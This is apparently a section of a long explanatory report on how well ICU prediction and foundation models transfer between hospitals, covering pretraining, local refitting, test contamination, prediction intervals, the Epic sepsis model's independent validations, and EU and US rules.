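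*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* also compared outside models with one another. On MIMIC, the Stanford model had a significantly higher AUROC than a model pretrained at SickKids, and at SickKids it beat one pretrained on MIMIC. Both results held with and without continued pretraining. Each model was pretrained at a single institution, so the number of institutions can't explain the difference. Variety among the patients may have mattered as much as the size of the Stanford dataset, since Stanford treats both adults and children, while SickKids treats children and MIMIC's ICU patients are adults.

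The country the training data comes from could matter too. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* applies an American model to predicting length of stay in an Italian hospital, and points out that a pretrained model reflects the diseases, guidelines and treatment pathways of the place where its data was collected.

*PULSE-ICU* shows that a little local data can recover some of the performance a model loses at a new hospital. Its developers pretrained the model on 57,726 stays in MIMIC-IV, then trained it further on Boston outcomes. Without local data, its average AUROC on outside datasets was about 0.65. With 1% of the labelled data from Bern, at most about 300 stays, the AUROC rose to between 0.812 and 0.861, depending on which part of each patient's long record the model received.

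Such a large gain from so few patients suggests that the model mostly had to adjust to a different record format. It had learned from 951 kinds of events in Boston, while the Bern data had 38. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a much simpler network on MIMIC-IV, using the same 52 harmonised variables at every hospital. It predicted death in Bern with an AUROC of 0.808 without training on any data from Bern. The two studies selected patients differently, but a larger model clearly does not remove the need to match inputs across hospitals.

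PULSE-ICU also compared its pretrained model with the same network trained from scratch on each outside dataset, which isolates the effect of pretraining. On every dataset except eICU, the pretrained model with 30% of the local data beat the network trained from scratch on all of it. On eICU, which has 127,549 stays, pretraining brought only a modest gain.

Jagd and colleagues found a similar pattern with their open-source model, which they pretrained on pooled databases and then fine-tuned to predict death. Its advantage over conventional training was clearest with about 10,000 local samples, more than many hospitals could supply.

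None of this shows that foundation models help patients. *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness* (2026) notes that researchers have published hundreds of machine-learning models for ICU decisions, but that only a handful have been used in patient care and even fewer have undergone rigorous trials.

### When should a hospital stop using outside data?

Londschien and colleagues measured how the best use of external data changes as a hospital collects more of its own. They drew random groups of 25, 35, 50, 70, 100 and more patients from the target database, 20 times for each size, and compared three models:

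- The external model, trained on the other databases and left unchanged. Its error is a flat line, because it uses no local patients.
- A local model trained only on the target's patients. Its error starts high and falls as patients are added.
- The external model refitted with the target's patients.

The points where these curves cross divide the graph into three regions. With very few local patients, the unchanged external model is best, because refitting mostly adds noise. With more patients, the refitted model is best. With very many, the local model does as well as the refitted one, and the external data no longer add anything.

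For linear models, the researchers refit by minimising

$$\sum_{i}(y_i - X_i\beta)^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta - \beta_{\text{source}}\rVert^2$$

over the local patients. The second term pulls the coefficients towards those of the external model, $\beta_{\text{source}}$. With one standardised input, α acts like a number of extra patients who all agree with the external model. Suppose the external coefficient is 0.30, the local estimate is 0.50 and α is 500. With 100 local patients the refitted coefficient is 0.33, with 500 it is 0.40, and with 5,000 it is 0.48.

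Boosted trees can be adapted to local data by keeping the rules each tree uses to sort patients into groups, called leaves, and changing only the number each leaf adds to the prediction. The new number is a weighted average of the old one and an estimate from local patients. For example, if the old number is 0.10 with a weight of 0.8, and the local estimate is −0.06, the new number is 0.068. A leaf that no local patient reaches keeps its old number.

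Keeping the questions fixed limits how far the model can adapt, which helps explain why a local model eventually catches up. In the simplified calculation above, an ideal combination of the two models is never worse than either alone. The first and last regimes appear because real developers have to estimate the weights from limited data, and because refitting can't change everything about a model.

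For five of the six core databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the database and task. They stopped helping once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. The external training sets had roughly 140,000 to 290,000 patients before exclusions for missing labels, so replacing one local patient took about 10 to 200 external patients.

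The upper figures are uncertain because only eICU and MIMIC-IV have more than 50,000 patients available for training, and the researchers extrapolated the curves for the other databases. Refitting trees is also only one way to adapt a model. ICareFM's result in Stuttgart, where it was compared with local models trained on more than 60,000 stays, suggests that a different model can still gain from outside data even when a hospital has that much of its own.

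The external data were much less useful for the unusual databases. For predicting lactate or creatinine at the Chinese children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients. The researchers had expected Salzburg to be an ordinary target, but it was about as dissimilar as the Chicago database they had set aside as unusual.

Counting patients can be misleading, however, because some hospitals collect far more data on each one. For the lactate task, Salzburg has about 23 labelled samples per patient and eICU has fewer than three. A local model therefore learns more from a hundred patients in Salzburg than from a hundred in eICU, which makes external data look less valuable in Salzburg even if patients in both are equally similar to the external ones. This can't explain the creatinine result at the children's hospital, which has only about two samples per patient.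 The more likely reason there is that infants' normal creatinine levels differ from adults'.

### A decision for a hospital with 500 patients

Suppose a hospital has an external model and 500 past ICU patients with known outcomes. Adding those patients to the 285,000 external ones and retraining would achieve almost nothing, because the 500 would have less than 0.2% of the weight in the average loss. The hospital therefore has to choose between using the external model unchanged, refitting it, and training its own.

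The n + K rule from the simplified calculation gives a rough idea of what each choice is worth, in equivalent local patients.

| Hospital | External model alone | Local model alone | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult ICU, external data worth little | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Adult ICU, external data worth a lot | 15,000 | 500 | 15,500 |
| Children's ICU, predicting creatinine | 100 | 500 | 600 |

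An ordinary adult ICU should not train its own model from scratch, but whether it should refit is less clear. Refitting adds the equivalent of a third more patients in the first row and 3% more in the second, where noise from choosing the weights could easily cancel the gain. In the children's ICU, the local model already beats the external one, and the external data can contribute only a little.

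The hospital can estimate which row it is in by cross-validation. It divides its patients into five groups of 100, refits the external model on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has served as the test set. It tests a purely local model in the same way. If the local model, trained on only 400 patients, does as well as the external one, the hospital is probably unlike those in the pool.

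The comparison will be noisy. If 50 of the 500 patients died, the difference between two models' AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.03, under the same assumptions as the earlier paired-testing example, so differences below about 0.06 could be due to chance. For an adult ICU, a sensible default is to use the external model, either unchanged or refitted in a way that keeps it close to the original, unless the local results clearly favour something else.

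The hospital can also use its patients to recalibrate the external model. With 50 deaths among 500 patients, it can estimate the calibration intercept with a standard error of about 0.15 to 0.2. If the model predicts twice the true odds of death, the intercept is −0.69, so the hospital can detect the error and correct most of it. Since pooled models often overestimate risk, recalibration is probably the most valuable use of the local data. The hospital can reuse the cross-validated predictions for this step, so it doesn't have to set aside more patients.

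### Has the model already seen the test hospital?

The more data a model learns from, the harder it is to find a hospital that is new to it. PULSE-ICU's external tests include the PhysioNet 2012 dataset, which comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, but from earlier years. Jagd and colleagues' test on MIMIC-III has the same weakness. ICareFM learned from so many public ICU databases that a private dataset, such as Stuttgart's, is a cleaner test.

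Pretraining can also leak information, even without outcome labels. A model that predicts death from first-day data may have been pretrained on the rest of the same patient's stay, including the final hours. PULSE-ICU's pretraining and fine-tuning cohorts in Boston are almost the same size, with 57,726 and 57,693 stays, so they probably overlap heavily. If the pretraining data included the test patients, the Boston scores are too high and the apparent drop in performance at other hospitals is too large. Developers can prevent this by setting test patients aside before pretraining.

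It is harder to tell whether a general-purpose language model was trained on the test data, because these models learn from text across the web and their developers rarely publish a full list of training data. The agreements for MIMIC and eICU forbid researchers from sharing the full records, but anyone can download the records from the PhysioNet challenges of 2012 and 2019, as well as small demonstration extracts of MIMIC and eICU. A language model may have memorised some of these records. Its training data probably also includes papers that report each database's death rate, which could improve its calibration on that database but not on others.

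Researchers can look for memorised records by giving the model the start of a patient's table and checking whether it reproduces the rest exactly. A failed match doesn't rule out contamination, because the model can retain useful information from a record without being able to reproduce it exactly. Records of patients admitted after the model's training ended are a safer test, as are records from a hospital that has never released any.

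Even an uncontaminated language model can't correct for concept shift unless the prompt contains information that distinguishes the hospitals. It may also give different answers for the same patient when one hospital writes "creatinine 1.2 mg/dl" and another writes the same value as "Crea 106 µmol/l". To separate these problems, researchers can first rewrite one hospital's records in the other's format and measure how much the predictions change, then compare the predictions with outcomes at each hospital.

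## What can a benchmark result tell a hospital about to use a model?

A benchmark usually reports how well a model did on average at the hospitals where researchers tested it. A hospital considering the model needs to know how well it will do at a new site, its own. The relevant sample size for predicting that is the number of hospitals tested rather than the number of patients.

### An interval for the next hospital

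Suppose researchers test a model at ten hospitals that supplied no training data, each large enough that chance variation between patients hardly matters. The AUROCs have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.04. With k hospitals, a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for the average over all hospitals of this kind is

$$m \pm t_{k-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

and the interval for one more hospital is

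$$m \pm t_{k-1}\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

The multiplier $t_{k-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution. For ten hospitals it is 2.26 instead of 1.96, because ten hospitals give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The table applies both formulas to different numbers of hospitals, keeping the mean and standard deviation the same.

| Hospitals tested | Interval for the average | Interval for the next hospital |
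|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.60–1.00 |
| 10 | 0.77–0.83 | 0.71–0.89 |
| 100 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.72–0.88 |

Testing a model at more hospitals makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between hospitals, so the last column hardly changes after the first ten. If a hospital needs an AUROC of at least 0.75, there is about a one in eight chance, based on the ten-hospital result, that the model will fall short.

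A standard deviation of 0.04 in AUROC is realistic. When Singh and colleagues moved models between eICU hospitals, the middle half of the AUROCs spanned 0.055, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04 if they are normally distributed.

Calibration can vary much more than discrimination. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for predicting death from COVID-19 in hospital, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, with an interval of 0.63 to 0.87 for a new group. Overall, the number of deaths was 65% of the number predicted, but the interval for a new group ran from 23% to 189%.

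### Is the next hospital like the tested ones?

The calculation assumes that the next hospital is drawn at random from the same population as the tested ones. This is hard to believe for most hospitals when the tested ones come from public ICU data. The nine databases that Londschien and colleagues combined cover only five countries: the United States, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Austria and China. Most of the hospitals are in eICU, whose records date from 2014 and 2015, before COVID-19. The Bern and Amsterdam data come from university hospitals.

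A large American hospital with remote monitoring has some reason to trust an interval based on eICU, although its own records are more than ten years newer. A district hospital in Spain or Kenya has very little reason to trust it. The interval is probably too narrow for such a hospital, and may also be centred on the wrong value. No formula can correct for this, because data from the tested hospitals can't show how different other kinds of hospital are.

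### The Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals

The best-documented case of a model that disappointed its users is a sepsis warning system from Epic Systems. Epic's records software had 41% of the US inpatient market in 2025. The company built the first version of the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It is a logistic regression that repeatedly scores each patient from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

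Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected the independent tests in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. One test covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in a single network.

| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
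| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

None of the nine hospitals reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. Their results have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so the formulas give an interval of 0.60 to 0.71 for the average and 0.49 to 0.82 for the next hospital. On these figures, another hospital would have had about a 9% chance of reaching 0.76. Hospitals outside the network may well differ more than those within it.

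A hospital could have predicted its score better than this interval does by using what it knew about its own patients. The AUROC was lower at hospitals where sepsis was more common (correlation −0.80), so a hospital with a sepsis rate of 12% should have expected a score near the bottom of the range. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. Without an oracle for comparison, we can't tell how much of the shortfall at hospitals A and B any model could have avoided.

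Patel and colleagues pooled these hospitals with two studies from the University of Michigan and obtained an estimate of 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70. That interval is for the average across hospitals and is much too narrow to use for a single hospital. The two Michigan studies cover overlapping periods, so the pool counts some patients twice.

At least one Epic model came close to its reported accuracy in independent tests. The company's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 in those tests, against 0.80 in Epic's own. Yet in one of the studies its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals, so the average would have misled some of them about how accurate the model was for their own patients.

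### What counted as a correct prediction

The change of hospital explains only part of the gap between Epic's figures and the independent ones. A University of Michigan researcher, quoted in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but had identified sepsis from billing codes alone. The Michigan team used clinical criteria, which also give a time of onset.

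*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much timing matters, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. It took the highest score each patient reached before a cut-off time and varied the cut-off.

| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
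| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before staff ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row covers the same model, hospital and patients. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, and a score that rises after a doctor has ordered them can look like a correct prediction. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

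The last row may make the model look worse than it is. An early cut-off gives many sepsis patients fewer chances to receive a high score, which could push the AUROC below 0.5 even for a model with some skill. The last two rows still matter more to a hospital than the first, because the first includes warnings that came too late to help.

Hospitals also had to choose the score at which to raise an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's summary of the first Michigan study, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms and suit doctors and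 nurses better. That is true, but the model would then have missed more than 67% of the cases.

### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees and can be trained on each hospital's own records. According to figures from Epic in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

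Wong and colleagues tested the second version at four American health systems, on 227,091 encounters after each system had started using it. The table gives the results when each system's threshold is set so that the model detects 60% of the sepsis cases that the study included.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
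| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version of the model outperformed the first at all four sites. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's AUROC roughly matches the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

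However, all four systems had trained the model on their own past patients before using it, so the study measures domain adaptation, not performance at held-out hospitals. Four systems are also too few to predict much about a fifth, for which the formula gives an interval from 0.71 to the maximum of 1.

In the first hour of a visit, the model's scores are unreliable until a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then (last row). At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total. The share of patients this excludes will vary with how quickly a hospital draws and processes blood.

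Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, again after local training, without showing staff the scores. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. That spread within one hospital group is almost as wide as the spread between the four systems above, so hospitals that use different definitions can't compare their AUROCs.

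The choice of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and a model can easily rank most of those patients below someone with sepsis. With the definition used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The second figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants warnings for its wards.

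Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not drop significantly when they counted only scores from before staff recognised sepsis. There was little or no drop when they used blood cultures or antibiotics to mark recognition, but when they used the first lactate test, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under the definition used in training. Doctors often order lactate because they suspect sepsis, so some of the second version's accuracy may still come from their suspicions.

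### What a held-out-hospital test would have caught

A test at new hospitals would probably have revealed the first version's weak ranking, but only if it covered enough hospitals and a mix of them, including some with as much sepsis as A and B. With only three health systems, the interval for the next hospital is very wide, even when all three have held-back data.

The same test could have missed the problem with billing codes, because the scores might have looked fine if every test hospital had labelled sepsis that way. It would also have missed the problem with timing, since doctors at new hospitals order antibiotics too. With the right labels and time stamps, researchers could have caught both problems at a single hospital, as Kamran and colleagues did.

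An AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a hospital can't use a benchmark that reports only AUROCs to estimate how many alerts its staff will get. Benchmark designers could fix this by choosing a threshold at the training hospitals, applying it unchanged at each new one, and reporting how many cases the model catches and how many alerts it raises. The thresholds of 14 and 37 in Wong and colleagues' study suggest that the results would often be poor, although each threshold came from a health system with its own trained version of the model.

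No test on past records can show how staff will respond to alerts. Nurses may act on them or learn to ignore them, depending on the hospital. The second version calculates a score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold as an alert and found that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would mean fewer alerts, but not more accurate ones.

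There is little evidence that patients benefit. Dutta and colleagues found one study suggesting a benefit, in which the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after the hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. They doubt the result because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and the hospital may have started to record milder cases at the same time.

### Should local testing replace external validation?

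After criticism of the first version of its model, Epic moved from one model for every hospital to local training. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that testing should become local too. They argue that researchers choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. An AUROC measured elsewhere is also weak evidence of whether the model will improve care in a particular hospital.

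Their strongest argument is about models that use what they call operational inputs, which describe how a hospital delivers care rather than the patient's body. Such a model will not work equally well everywhere, and perhaps should not. If a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how.

They propose that each hospital test a model before using it and keep testing it afterwards:

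1. Run the model on the hospital's past records.
2. Run it on current patients in silent mode, storing its predictions without showing them to staff, and compare them with what happens.
3. Fine-tune it on the data from the silent period.
4. Repeat the test regularly once the model is in use, and update the model when it gets worse.

A hospital without past records can start with the silent period. *All models are local* (2023), a preprint, concludes that such a hospital can't rely instead on a test in a similar population, because nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and because two hospitals with similar patients can have very different equipment and routines. The poor record of such comparisons within eICU supports this conclusion.

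Some of the preprint's evidence is weaker than it sounds. It cites Singh and colleagues for testing a model on 179 hospitals and finding that shifts significantly affect performance. But their transfers between single hospitals involved only ten hospitals, and the typical AUROC barely fell. The variation in performance between hospitals supports the case for local testing much better than the average drop does.

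Van Calster and colleagues also say that no model is validated once and for all, because patients, measurements and medical practice vary between places and change over time. Their example of change over time is EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% in 2001, when the actual rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% in 2011, when the actual rate was 2.8%. The AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that checked only how well the model ranked patients would have missed the growing overprediction.

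But they conclude instead that models need more external validation, at many places and with the differences between places reported, followed by a local test before use. They object to journals requiring a single external test with every new model, because researchers may then pick whichever dataset gives a good result. They think good results at tens of varied locations would be reassuring but would not guarantee good results at the next one. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) also defend external validation, together with robustness tests, as a way to estimate how a model will perform in varied settings.

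Local testing also has limits, starting with the number of cases. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that testing needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study, which serve rural areas, had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, one such hospital would need almost a year to collect 100 cases. Under the strictest of the three definitions of sepsis it would need nearly five years, and by then the model or the hospital would probably have changed.

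Testing also becomes harder once staff act on the predictions. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of death for each of 100 patients, and its alerts lead to treatment that saves 10 of the 40 who would have died. The next local test finds 30 deaths, so the model appears to overestimate risk. If the hospital recalibrates the prediction to 30% and sends alerts only for risks above 35%, similar patients no longer get the early treatment, and deaths return to 40 per 100. Repeated tests need to account for treatment, which a simple comparison of predictions and outcomes doesn't do.

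A hospital can best estimate a model's performance by combining benchmark results with its own test. For example, the ten-hospital benchmark from the start of this section predicts an AUROC of 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.042. Suppose the hospital's own test on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom died, gives 0.72, with a standard error of about 0.025. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared error gives a combined estimate of 0.74. With only 100 local patients, the estimate would stay much closer to 0.80. Good external evidence therefore helps small hospitals most, and they also need it to decide which model is worth testing at all. If local testing replaced external validation altogether, a small hospital would have very little evidence.

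### What guidelines and laws require

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models. Its items include the number and location of the centres, whether and how researchers measured differences in performance between clusters such as hospitals, and the results if they did. A study can therefore follow the checklist and still publish only a pooled AUROC. Both recent studies of the second Epic model followed it, yet Wong and colleagues combined six Emory hospitals into one result, and Dutta and colleagues grouped nine hospitals into three types in their main results. A companion checklist, TRIPOD-Cluster, covers data from several hospitals in more detail.

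In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems, which include most medical software that needs approval from an outside body. Training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system, as far as that purpose requires. A developer who trained a model only on Boston patients would have trouble justifying its sale to hospitals in Poland. But Article 10 doesn't require a test at a held-out hospital or a separate score for each site.

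The Act as passed in 2024 applies Article 10 to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, and to a separate list of high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 August 2028 for medical devices and 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, so developers need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

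American rules rely more on disclosure. Under a federal rule in force since January 2025, companies that sell certified health records software must give users information about the predictive tools they supply with it. That information includes who tested the tool on outside data, in what setting and with what results. A company may state that the information isn't available, so the rule doesn't require external testing. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping these disclosure requirements. Even without the rule, a hospital can ask for the same information before it signs a contract.

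The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, but US law exempts some decision-support software if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. For AI that needs authorisation, the FDA can approve manufacturers' planned changes in advance, including updates for individual sites, which makes local training easier. Since May 2025, a separate anti-discrimination rule has required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or age as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination. In eICU, racial gaps in missed deaths varied from one transfer to the next, so a developer's figures from other hospitals may not be enough to meet that duty.
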